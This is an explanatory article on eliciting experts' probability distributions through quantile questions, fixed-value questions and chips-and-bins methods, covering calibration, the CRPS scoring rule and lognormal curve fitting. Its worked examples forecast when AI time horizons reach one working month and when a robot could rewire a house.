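# Graphical and numerical methods for eliciting probability distributions from experts

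## What is being elicited, and how its quality is judged

Expert elicitation is the practice of drawing out a person's beliefs about an unknown quantity and recording them as probabilities. Analysts use it when data are scarce, for instance when planning around a technology that does not exist yet. They seek the expert's subjective probability distribution, which shows how likely the expert thinks each possible value is. A single best guess omits most of this information. O'Hagan (2018) describes one common use, in which the distribution serves as the "prior" of a Bayesian analysis, the starting belief that later data revise. Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) acknowledge doubts about whether elicitation can be done properly or should be attempted, but reply that in practice it brings statisticians closer to their clients and to colleagues who know the subject.

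An expert can express a distribution as numbers, as probability spread over a set of ranges, or as a drawing of possible futures. The same expert may give different distributions in different formats, so an analyst choosing among them needs a standard for judging their quality.

### The running example: one working month

The example used throughout is AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR times human professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns in *Task-Completion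 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* against reading it as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

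Now suppose that on 1 December 2026 an interviewer asks an invented expert: how many years will pass until AI time horizons reach one working month, about 167 hours? Going from 27 to 167 hours takes roughly 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is nine or ten months. At the older pace of seven months it is a year and a half. (In a January 2026 note from METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors gave 2030 as the date from extending the long-run trend, which shows how far the outlook has moved in under a year.)

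The expert has reasons not to just copy the first of these numbers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the human times in the new task set are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons take more than four months to grow by that factor. Equal multiples of task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

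### One belief, seen three ways

Suppose the expert thinks the milestone is equally likely to come before or after one year from now. The expert sees a one-in-four chance that it comes within eight months and a one-in-four chance that it takes longer than eighteen months, including a small chance that it takes much longer. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale) fits these beliefs exactly.

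| Years from 1 December 2026 | Chance the milestone has come by then | Density, in probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.68 |
| 0.67 | 25% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.04 |

The middle column shows the cumulative curve, which rises from 0 to 100% over time. The last column shows the density, which is the slope of that curve and has the familiar hump shape. A density must be multiplied by a length of time to give a probability. The probability for a single month is about 0.79 ÷ 12, or 6.6%, around eight months and 1.4% around two years.

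Reading the table backwards, from probability to value, gives quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. This expert's 25% quantile is 0.67 years, and the 50% quantile, or median, is one year. The 5% and 95% quantiles, 0.37 and 2.7 years, bound the expert's central 90% interval.

All three views contain the same information. Eliciting any of them is difficult because few people already think of their beliefs as a probability curve, such as a lognormal.

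### Ways of asking

| Format | What the asker supplies | What the expert supplies | The invented expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability question | A probability: "By when is the chance 50%?" | A value | One year |
| Fixed-value question | A value: "What is the chance within two years?" | A probability | 88% |
| Bin allocation | A row of ranges, and 20 chips worth 5% each | A number of chips for each range | 2 chips under six months, then 8, 5 and 2 for the next three half-years, 2 for the third year, 1 for anything later |
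| Trajectory sketch | A blank chart of time horizon against date | A set of hand-drawn paths, each meant as one draw from the expert's beliefs | 20 rising paths, 10 of which pass 167 hours within the first year |

Each format has limitations even in this idealised case. The chips, for instance, round a belief of 12% to 10%. With a trajectory sketch, the analyst finds where each path crosses 167 hours and builds the distribution from the crossing dates, so the expert never states a date or a probability.

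Elicitation methods can differ in what the expert has to judge and in how the expert enters the answer, and the common labels "graphical" and "numerical" mix these two differences. The invented expert could stack the chips on a screen or type "10, 40, 25, 10, 10, 5" into six boxes and would be making the same judgement either way. Typing "one year" and dragging a marker to that point on a time axis also express the same judgement. But moving from typed quantiles to stacked chips changes both the judgement and the way it is entered, so if the answers differ, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

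The way people enter a judgement can also alter it in small ways. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, gave participants a slider bar for each range and told them that a bar three times as long meant the range was three times as likely. The bars did not have to add up to 100, because the researchers rescaled them afterwards. Participants were therefore allocating probability to bins by judging ratios, without having to share out a fixed total.

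### Calibration, spread and anchoring

Calibration is the agreement between an expert's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated expert gives many events a probability of 30%, about 30% of them should occur. For intervals, calibration is measured by the hit rate, which is the share of the expert's intervals that contain the true value. A calibrated expert's 90% intervals have a hit rate close to 90%.

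One answer provides almost no evidence of an expert's calibration. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year. The forecast had a 20% quantile of around 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80% quantile of around 40. By March, Cotra already thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on a different set of tasks, fell between the 20% and 80% quantiles, but a badly calibrated forecaster could also have captured that value by luck. Even ten questions are few for judging calibration, because a perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten independent 90% intervals will capture seven or fewer true values about 7% of the time.

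Calibration is also easy to fake. An expert could get a 90% hit rate by giving nine intervals that run from tomorrow to the year 3000 and a tenth that is one minute wide. So a distribution's spread, or width, matters too. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) cite the principle that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, where "sharp" means having a small spread.

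Overprecision means giving a distribution that is too narrow for how accurate you are. It is common, and Soll and colleagues cite 90% intervals that contain the truth as little as half the time. You can't detect it from width alone, because the right width depends on what the person knows. For example, one of their questions was about the commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. Someone who knew the census figures could report the actual spread of commutes and be perfectly calibrated. Anyone else would need a wider distribution to cover both the variation among commuters and their own uncertainty about the city.

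Anchoring is the tendency for later answers to be drawn towards a number the expert saw or thought of first. If the interviewer opens by mentioning that the current trend points to nine or ten months, the expert's median may be closer to that than it otherwise would have been. The anchor can also come from the labels of a chart or the expert's own first guess.

### A score for a whole distribution

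Calibration and spread trade off against each other, so researchers who compare formats often want a single number that covers both. They can get one from a scoring rule, a formula that takes the distribution and the true value and returns a penalty. With some formulas, however, experts can lower their expected penalty by misstating their beliefs. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). They minimize their expected penalty by stating 100%. If the penalty is instead the squared distance, known as the Brier score, they minimize it by stating 70%.

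Statisticians call a rule *strictly proper* when, by the expert's own lights, reporting the true belief gives a better expected score than reporting anything else. For a whole distribution one such rule is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx$$

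Here $F$ is the expert's cumulative curve and $y$ is the value that turns out to be true. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ equals 0 for every $x$ before the true value and 1 from there on, which is the curve of someone who knew the answer in advance. In words: at each possible date, take the gap between the expert's probability that the milestone has come and the fact of whether it has, square the gap, and add up over all dates. That amounts to a Brier score for every date at once, which is why honesty pays at each point of the curve. The result is in the units of the quantity, here years, and lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign, so that higher is better.)

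The scores below are for the invented expert, a rival with the same median but half the spread on the logarithmic scale, and someone who just says "one year".

| Forecast | Score if the milestone comes at 1 year | Score if it comes at 2 years | Expected score if the expert's distribution is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert (90% interval 0.37 to 2.7 years) | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| The narrower rival (0.61 to 1.6 years) | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
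| "Exactly one year" | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |

For the single guess, the score is the distance between the guess and the true value. The rival scores better than the expert when the median turns out right and worse when it does not. In the last column the honest distribution has the best score, as it must under a strictly proper rule, but it beats one half as wide by only 0.04 years. The CRPS therefore gives experts a fairly weak incentive to avoid moderate overprecision, and an experiment needs many questions to distinguish such a difference from noise. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

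### Does the record match the belief, and does the belief match the world?

The last two subsections dealt with accuracy, which is how well a recorded distribution matches what happened. An earlier question is whether the record matches what the expert believes, which we call fidelity.

A recorded distribution can misstate an expert's belief and still look accurate once the outcome is known. For example, an interviewer might ask for a 90% interval for the time to a milestone, and the expert might write down "eight to eighteen months" when those are the 25% and 75% quantiles of the expert's belief. The recorded probability for that range is then 90%, but the expert's actual probability is 50%. If the milestone arrives at twelve months, the accuracy test won't reveal the error. A record can also match the expert's belief perfectly when the belief itself is foolish.

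Soll and colleagues offer evidence of such a gap. They told some participants the median of the distribution and left others to guess it. People who knew the median centred their answers better, but the two groups' distributions were nearly equally concentrated. After three experiments, the researchers concluded that people are aware of their lack of knowledge but do not know how to work it into a distribution. If this is right, much of overprecision is a failure to record doubt that people actually have. This is an inference, since nobody can observe the belief directly.

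Fidelity is hard to test because researchers have no independent access to what a participant believes. Most experiments ask about facts the researcher knows, such as a birth year or the weight of an aircraft, so they can test only accuracy. Researchers get nearer to fidelity by controlling the evidence, for example by showing participants a long run of draws from a known distribution and then asking them to report it, though this assumes that participants took in what they saw. Outside the laboratory, an analyst can ask for the same belief in two formats and look for contradictions, or read back what the answers imply ("so you see a one-in-eight chance that it takes more than two years?") and let the expert object. Facilitators do this in group protocols such as SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. Agreement shows that the expert is consistent but doesn't establish that the record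 matches what the expert believes.

A format can improve accuracy while recording people's beliefs less faithfully. Suppose a row of bins leads people to spread their chips more widely than they otherwise would. Because most people's distributions start out too narrow, their hit rates will improve, even though the recorded distributions are now further from what they believe. Someone who wants a usable forecast may welcome that, but it should worry anyone who wants to know what AI researchers actually think.

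## Asking for numbers: quantiles, fixed values and curve fitting

A facilitator asks about medians, quartiles and probabilities to get a few points on the expert's cumulative curve, then uses software to draw the rest. Facilitators avoid asking for a mean or a variance, because people judge these badly. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes some of the evidence. In a 1961 experiment, viewers saw grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds each, and in most cases their average estimate of the red share was within 5% of the truth. In another experiment, people who saw a skewed set of numbers judged its median fairly well but put its mean too close to the median. Dstl assumes that these findings also apply to experts judging future events, who have no such data in front of them. That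 seems reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it.

Suppose the milestone is more distant than a one-month time horizon: a robot that can rewire an ordinary house without human help. A robotics expert has to say how many years after December 2026 this will happen. The facilitator first has to define the question precisely, including which houses count, how many successes are needed and who inspects the work. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, describe a test from decision analysis: a clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking for more information.

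### Limits first, then the middle

The facilitator first asks for the lower plausible limit, saying "Give me a number of years so low that you'd be very surprised if the true figure were lower", and then asks for the upper limit in the same way. The robotics expert says 1 and 40. Starting with the limits helps keep the expert from fixing on a central guess, although any order of questions can create its own anchors.

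Limits cause trouble because "plausible" and "possible" mean different things. In its workshop script, Dstl asks for the highest and lowest values the quantity "could possibly be", then explains these as values it is "very, very unlikely" to lie beyond. An analyst who takes the first wording literally will treat the limits as absolute bounds, which they are not. Winkler and colleagues summarise an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which one group gave minimum and maximum possible values for various quantities. The true value fell outside those ranges 47% of the time. It fell outside 38% of the time for a group that gave "astonishingly" low and high values, and 46% of the time for a group that gave 1% and 99% quantiles. The wording of the question made little difference to how extreme people's answers were.

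The limits are useful for setting up a chart's axis and getting the expert to think about extremes, but the analyst shouldn't cut the distribution off at them. If the analyst gives zero probability to anything beyond 40 years, that probability will stay at zero under Bayes' theorem, whatever evidence comes later.

The facilitator next asks for the median by saying, "Name a number of years such that the robot is equally likely to take less time or more." The expert says 5. The facilitator can test this answer by asking whether the expert would rather win £10 if the robot arrives within five years or win £10 if it doesn't. If the expert prefers one of these bets, five years is not yet their median.

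Dstl advises facilitators to ask for the "most likely" value at this step, to avoid confusing people. This is a mistake for a skewed quantity, because the most likely value is the mode, where the density peaks, rather than the median. In the lognormal curve that the analyst later fits to the robotics expert's answers, the median is 5 years but the mode is 2.7 years, and there is only a 22% chance that the robot arrives before then. If the expert answered "2.7" and the facilitator recorded it as the median, the recorded median would be 2.3 years too early.

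In the bisection method, the facilitator then splits each half again. For the lower half, the facilitator asks, "Suppose you learned that it will take less than five years. At what point would you be torn between earlier and later?" The expert says 3 years, which is the lower quartile, or 25% quantile. The same question about the upper half gives an upper quartile of 8.5 years. In Dstl's version, the expert moves a divider between two coloured regions until a £10 bet on either looks equally attractive.

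People find the quartile questions hard. In January 2011 Dstl tried the procedure on four analysts, who estimated the road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford. They generally complained that they struggled at first to understand what the facilitator meant by these questions. One tempting error is to halve the range of values instead of the probability. Halfway between 5 years and the upper limit of 40 is 22.5 years, which for the robotics expert is about the 97% quantile.

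The consistency check catches errors like this. The answers divide the range into four parts: 1 to 3 years, 3 to 5, 5 to 8.5, and 8.5 to 40. The expert should think all four equally likely, and the true figure as likely to fall between 3 and 8.5 years as outside that range. An expert who would rather bet on one part than another needs to move a boundary.

With tertiles, the expert divides the range into three equally likely parts. For the robotics expert, the boundaries would be about 3.6 and 7 years. Dstl still asks for the median first, which provides an extra check because the median should fall inside the middle part.

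Other analysts ask for outer quantiles directly, usually the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles: "Give me a number of years that you see only a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding." The expert then gives some information about the tails, whereas with quartiles the fitted curve determines them almost entirely. For example, a lognormal with a median of 5 years and an upper quartile of 8.5 has a 99% quantile of 31 years. An expert might easily round the upper quartile to 8 or 9, which would move the 99% quantile to 25 or 38.

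The disadvantage is that people are bad at judging tails. Dstl attributes this to the difficulty of thinking of comparisons for unlikely events. Winkler and colleagues describe a study in which ten space scientists gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the reliability of space systems. The true value fell outside the outer quantiles in 35 of 80 cases, compared with the 8 expected from a calibrated group. Neither choice produces accurate tails on its own, which is why the feedback step at the end of the procedure is so important.

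### Asking for the probability

The facilitator can instead ask fixed-value questions, such as "What is the chance that a robot can do this within two years?", and repeat the question for five and fifteen years. A perfectly consistent expert whose 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 2, 5 and 15 years will answer 10%, 50% and 90%.

Experts sometimes give crossed answers, which contradict each other. For example, an expert might say that an event has a 30% chance of happening within five years and later give it a 25% chance within ten, even though anything that happens within five years also happens within ten. With quantiles, the same mistake is to give a 90% quantile that is earlier than the 75% quantile. The facilitator has to check for crossed answers before fitting anything, because a least-squares program can turn them into a smooth curve that shows no sign of the contradiction.

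A survey designer can choose the values in advance. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), some AI researchers gave probabilities for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead, and others gave years for 10%, 50% and 90%. In an interview, the facilitator can derive the values from what the expert has already said. In SHELF's hybrid procedure, the expert gives the limits $L$ and $U$ and the median $M$, and the facilitator then asks for the probability below $(2M+L)/3$ and the probability above $(2M+U)/3$. For limits of 1 and 40 years and a median of 5, these are the probabilities of less than 3.7 years and more than 16.7. The robotics expert should say roughly 35% and 6%. Another version starts with the limits and the mode, then asks for five probabilities. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola and colleagues, 2021) traces it to O'Hagan and to Jeremy Oakley.

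A different misunderstanding can spoil answers of either kind. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, interviewed eight experts about flows of steel through the US economy, using fixed intervals. One expert couldn't tell whether they wanted uncertainty about a single figure or the variation in that figure from month to month and region to region. The researchers found that a toy example and an explicit equation cleared this up. Someone answering the robot question could make the same mistake by describing how much harder some houses are than others. (Apart from this the interviews went better than the researchers had feared. They had worried about needing more than an hour, and most took under 30 minutes.)

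### Which kind of question gets better answers?

People, including AI researchers, answer the two kinds of question differently. Experimenters have therefore tested which kind gets more accurate answers, but their early results conflict.

Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards published a result in favour of fixed values in 1978. Winkler and colleagues report that true values fell in the extreme 2% of participants' distributions 34% of the time when participants gave quantiles, and only 5% of the time when they gave probabilities. But the experimenters chose the fixed values, and Winkler and colleagues suspect that these anchored the participants and accidentally improved their calibration. For example, if someone asks for the chance that a river is longer than 4,000 km, you learn that 4,000 km is a sensible figure to ask about.

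An experiment by Murphy and Winkler favoured quantiles instead. Four experienced weather forecasters predicted temperatures in Denver. Two gave quantiles by bisection, and two gave probabilities for intervals of fixed width around a median. The quantile intervals matched the observed frequencies much more closely. With only two forecasters per method, though, the difference may be due to their skill rather than the method.

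Hora, Hora and Dodd (1992), in *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables*, avoided that problem by having each person use both methods. The participants were working scientists and engineers in a formal elicitation about the risks of nuclear power stations. During their probability training, they gave distributions for facts from an almanac, each answering half the questions by bisection and the other half by stating probabilities for given intervals. Winkler and colleagues list two sets of 480 assessments from the study.

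The methods performed about equally well, with slightly better calibration for bisection. Hora and colleagues note that this contradicts the strong results of earlier studies, and they attribute the difference to how the studies obtained the end points of the distributions. If they are right, part of the apparent advantage of one kind of question came from how the extremes were set. The end points in their own study were poor. Winkler and colleagues report a surprise rate of 35%, where the expected rate was zero, even though the participants were technical people who had just had training. The almanac questions were outside their fields, however, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they would judge a reactor.

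Abbas, Budescu and colleagues returned to the question in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008). They used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose area represents a probability. In the fixed-probability condition, the wheel stayed the same and participants looked for a temperature that matched it. In the fixed-value condition, the temperature stayed the same and participants judged its percentile. According to Dong and colleagues, 72 students made judgements about the temperature in Palo Alto. With fixed probabilities, they gave the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. With fixed values, they gave probabilities for five temperatures, placed at those same percentages of the way along a range that each student had specified. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and compared the answers with 345 past readings.

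Fixed values won, by what Abbas and colleagues call a "slight but consistent" margin. Students crossed their answers less often, and their distributions were somewhat more accurate and more precise. They were also slightly faster. The preference figures are the most tangible part of the result: 50 of the 72 students preferred fixed values, and the other 22 preferred quantiles or had no preference. The advantage therefore amounted to a small gain in the same direction on every measure, along with a clear majority who found the task more congenial. (Mikkola and colleagues give the number of participants as 103 and name the quantile method as the winner, which is the reverse of what Abbas and colleagues report.)

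This experiment is harder to dismiss than the one from 1978, because the test values came from each student's own range and not from the experimenter. But it tested people on a quantity that varies from day to day and has a long record, unlike the date when robots will learn to rewire houses. Hora and colleagues, whose participants were older and more expert, found a slight edge in the opposite direction. Together, the two studies give no good reason to expect a large gain in accuracy from either kind of question. Fixed-value questions are faster and produce fewer crossings, but quantile questions don't suggest any numbers of years to the expert.

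Spacing may matter more for a question about a distant technology. If the analyst applied the rule from the temperature experiment to the robotics expert's range of 1 to 40 years, the five test values would be about 3, 11, 21, 30 and 38 years. The expert's probabilities would be 25%, 83%, 96%, 99% and 99.5%, so three of the five questions would be about the last 4% of the distribution, and none would be about the first two years. If the analyst spaced the values evenly on a logarithmic scale instead, they would be 1.2, 2.5, 6.3, 16 and 33 years, and the probabilities would be 3%, 19%, 62%, 93% and 99%. Hora and colleagues found some evidence that logarithmic scales improve calibration.

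### From three answers to a curve

Three answers don't define a distribution, so the analyst has to choose a family of curves and find the member that best fits the answers. Dstl lists the families available in SHELF's software: normal, Student-t, beta, gamma, lognormal and log-Student-t. SHELF now distributes the fitting tools as an R package, with apps for people who don't want to write code. The lognormal is a natural first choice for the robot, because a time until an event can't be negative and its distribution usually has a long right tail.

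"Closest" usually means least squares on the cumulative curve. If the expert gives a probability $p_i$ for the event happening within $x_i$ years, the analyst looks for the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln x_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - p_i\right]^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, $e^{\mu}$ is the median in years, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation on the log scale. Each term is the squared vertical gap between the fitted curve and one of the expert's points. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) says that practice has largely settled on this method. It proposes an alternative in which the expert supplies example values and rates how plausible each is, and the analyst fits the density to those ratings. Analysts can also minimise the horizontal gaps between the stated quantiles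 and the curve's quantiles.

For the robotics expert's answers of 2, 5 and 15 years at 10%, 50% and 90%, the formula gives a median of 5.1 years and a $\sigma$ of 0.78. Many experts would be annoyed if their median changed, and a simpler calculation keeps it at 5. On the log scale, the 10% and 90% quantiles of a normal curve are each 1.28 standard deviations from the median. The lower answer implies a standard deviation of $\ln(5/2)/1.28 = 0.715$, and the upper answer implies $\ln(15/5)/1.28 = 0.857$. No lognormal with this median can fit both answers, because the expert's beliefs are more skewed than a lognormal allows. Averaging the two standard deviations gives a $\sigma$ of 0.786.

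The lognormal with a median of 5 and a $\sigma$ of 0.786 has a 10% quantile of 1.8 years and a 90% quantile of 13.7 years, where the expert said 2 and 15. It gives a 12% chance within two years and a 92% chance within fifteen, compared with the expert's 10% and 90%. Most people would accept discrepancies of that size, and the facilitator can show them to the expert and ask whether the curve is close enough.

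However, a small vertical gap can correspond to a large horizontal one. One percentage point of probability corresponds to about five weeks near the median of this curve, but to six years between the 98% and 99% quantiles. A fit that looks excellent on the cumulative curve may therefore be wrong by years in the tail, where the expert gave no answer to compare it with.

### Reading the tail back to the expert

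The 99% quantile of the fitted lognormal is 31 years. The expert gave only three answers about the middle of the distribution, so this figure also depends on the analyst's choice of family, and a different family gives a very different number. The table compares the lognormal with a heavier-tailed log-Student-t distribution, whose median and spread come from the same simple calculation. It has three degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how heavy the tails are).

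| Chance that the robot has arrived | Expert's answer (years) | Lognormal | Log-Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | not asked | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 15 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 95% | not asked | 18 | 21 |
| 99% | not asked | 31 | 82 |

The curves have identical quantiles at the three points where the expert answered, but their 99% quantiles are half a century apart. Goodness of fit does not help to choose between them. The log-Student-t has a slightly smaller squared error on the cumulative curve, so software that selects the best-fitting family would choose it over the lognormal. But that difference comes from a fraction of a percentage point near the 10% and 90% quantiles and gives no information about what the expert thinks of the 2050s.

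The choice of curve doesn't matter for some uses of the distribution. If a training college only wants to know whether the robot is more likely than not to arrive within ten years, either curve will do. But an average over the whole distribution depends heavily on the tail. The mean waiting time is 6.8 years under the lognormal and infinite under the log-Student-t.

The remedy is to calculate what the curve implies and let the expert object. Dstl has the facilitator show the 5% and 95% quantiles and ask the expert to consider why the quantity is unlikely to be that small or that large. This is good practice, because asking for reasons is better than asking only for agreement. But it wouldn't be enough in the robot example, where the two curves have 95% quantiles of 18 and 21 years, and hardly anyone has beliefs precise enough to accept one and reject the other. The facilitator has to ask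 about more extreme values and make the question concrete, such as "This curve gives about a 1% chance that it takes more than 30 years. The other one gives 3%. Is either of those close to what you think?" The expert may find that hard to answer, for the same reason that people are bad at stating extreme quantiles. But reacting to a specific claim seems easier than producing a number unprompted, and experts will often object immediately if a tail is badly wrong.

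In *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes*, Alhussain and Oakley (2017) describe an expert who changed his judgements after feedback. They asked him how long he needed to translate a page of a book into Arabic. He gave plausible bounds of 5 and 70 minutes for a randomly selected page, and 5% and 95% quantiles of 30 and 40 minutes for his mean time. The researchers used his answers to calculate a 90% interval of 12 to 23 minutes for the fifth-quickest page. He thought those times were too long, revised his judgements and accepted the new curve as reasonable. None of the original questions had been about his quickest pages, so the error would have gone uncorrected without the feedback.

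Sometimes the objection shows that the whole family of distributions is wrong. Suppose the robotics expert replies that there is at least a 5% chance of waiting more than 30 years, because regulators might forbid unsupervised robots from doing electrical work. The lognormal with a median of 5 and a 90% quantile of 15 gives a lower chance than that, and so does the log-Student-t in the table. The expert has two scenarios in mind, so the facilitator should probably ask for the chance of a ban, then for the waiting time with a ban and without one. SHELF has an app for combining such answers, and the resulting distribution can have more than one peak. A similar approach is needed when an expert thinks the robot may never arrive, since every family on Dstl's list assumes that it eventually will.

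Feedback can also mislead, because a smooth curve on a screen looks authoritative and a tired expert may agree to whatever the software has drawn. It therefore helps to publish the distribution with a note of which quantiles the expert stated, which the expert accepted on seeing them, and which nobody discussed. Otherwise a reader who sees "99% by 2058" will take it for a robotics expert's opinion, when it may be a result of fitting a lognormal.

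## Spreading probability over bins

Some experts struggle with quartile questions even after training. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes a pilot in which experts gave a median and two quartiles, and some of the resulting distributions were U-shaped and looked nothing like what the experts believed. An expert can produce such a curve by mistaking the quartiles for values near the limits. If a percentage can lie anywhere from 0 to 100 and the expert puts the quartiles at 10 and 90, a quarter of the probability has to fit between 0 and 10 and another quarter between 90 and 100. Training reduced these misunderstandings but did not end them, which is partly why the drug developers came to prefer bin allocation.

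Statisticians also call bin allocation "roulette", "trial roulette", or "chips and bins". Each range's probability is the share of the chips that the expert puts in it, so the expert doesn't have to know what a quartile is or even state a probability.

### Running the procedure

The facilitator and the expert first agree on a range. The instructions for MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a free web version of SHELF's software, recommend the smallest range that the expert is certain contains the true value. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* takes another version from Johnson and colleagues, in which the expert marks a best estimate on the axis with an X before marking the limits. That order lets the expert anchor on the best estimate, which starting with the limits is meant to prevent.

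The facilitator then divides the range into bins, usually of equal width. Equal widths work badly for the house-wiring robot. A range that will certainly contain its arrival might run from 0 to 100 years, so each of ten bins would cover a decade. An expert who believes the lognormal from the previous section, with a median of 5 years, would put 16 of 20 chips in the first bin, 3 in the second and 1 in the third. The chips would not show how the expert's probability is distributed within the first ten years. Bins whose boundaries double (2, 4, 8 and 16 years) suit this belief much better.

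Next the expert gets the chips, usually 20 of them, worth 5% each. Many people need help to understand what a chip stands for. In *Expert predictions of changes in vegetation condition reveal perceived risks*, the researchers handed out 100 chips and told experts to imagine 100 trials of the same scenario and estimate how many would end in each bin. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* describes two extreme patterns that a facilitator could use as examples: all the chips in one column for complete certainty, and all of them along the bottom row for complete uncertainty. (With doubling bins, the flat row is a strong opinion. It makes the two years from 2 to 4 as likely as the eight years from 8 to 16.)

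The chips form a histogram as the expert places them, and the expert moves them until it looks right. The chips should be easy to move. In *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons’ Beliefs*, vets recorded their beliefs about footrot treatments for sheep by sticking 20 five-pence coins to a laminated sheet with adhesive putty, so that they could peel the coins off.

Finally, the analyst either keeps the histogram as it is or fits a curve to it. To fit a curve, the software adds up the chips from the left. If the robotics expert puts 2, 5, 7, 4 and 2 chips in the doubling bins, the cumulative probabilities are 10% by two years, 35% by four, 70% by eight and 90% by sixteen. The analyst can then fit a lognormal to these four points by least squares. Two points would be enough to determine a lognormal, so the extra points can reveal that it is the wrong family.

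Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, point out that experts who place chips in bins still haven't seen the curve that the analyst will use. They tested two ways of showing it on nine university-trained adults. In one version, participants placed 20 chips, saw the fitted curve and could then revise. In the other, they placed at least seven, and the curve changed with every chip. Five of the seven people who tried both preferred the live curve. It may also tempt people to move chips to make the curve look nicer, which the study wasn't designed to detect. All nine said that the result represented their beliefs accurately, even though three said they hadn't understood the chips in at least one version, so an expert's approval of the final curve is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems.

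People at least give similar answers when they repeat the task. Rakow, O'Hagan and Buck (2006), in *TRIAL ROULETTE*, collected over 700 distributions from 121 participants, who placed poker chips on a printed grid. In 141 cases a participant judged the same quantity twice, and the median correlation between the two sets of stacks was 0.94.

### From poker chips to drawn histograms

Decision Science News' *Build your own distribution builders* traces the method to Kabus, who used poker chips in 1976. In Kabus's example, the bins covered the interest rate one year ahead in quarter-point steps from 4% to 6.75%. Gore introduced the roulette version in 1987, according to *Prior knowledge elicitation*, and medical researchers adopted it.

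In 2000 Dan Goldstein, Bill Sharpe and Phil Blythe moved the chips onto a screen with the Distribution Builder. The user drags markers into bins, typically 100 markers worth 1% each, and can't submit the answer until every marker is in place. Delavande and Rohwedder's "balls and bins" (2008) is similar, but the user clicks to add or remove balls, often 20, and sees how many are left. Both tools rule out crossed answers, since the probabilities always add up to 100% and no bin can hold less than nothing. (The SPIES method of 2010 kept the full row of bins but went back to typed numbers.)

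The analyst's choices in setting up these interfaces can influence the expert's answers. In André's *distBuilder*, a free library for building such tools, the analyst sets the range and the number of bins, balls and rows. The number of rows limits how many balls can be stacked in a bin. One example in the documentation has 60 balls and 10 rows, so no bin can hold more than a sixth of the probability, and a user who is nearly certain of the answer can't record that. The analyst can also put balls in the bins before the user starts, which is convenient but gives the user an anchor.

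For SHELF's roulette screen, the code in Oakley's *Elicit judgements and fit distributions interactively* divides the number of chips in each stack by the number placed so far, with no fixed total. Adding a 21st chip lowers the probability each chip represents from 5% to 4.8%, so the facilitator has to keep count.

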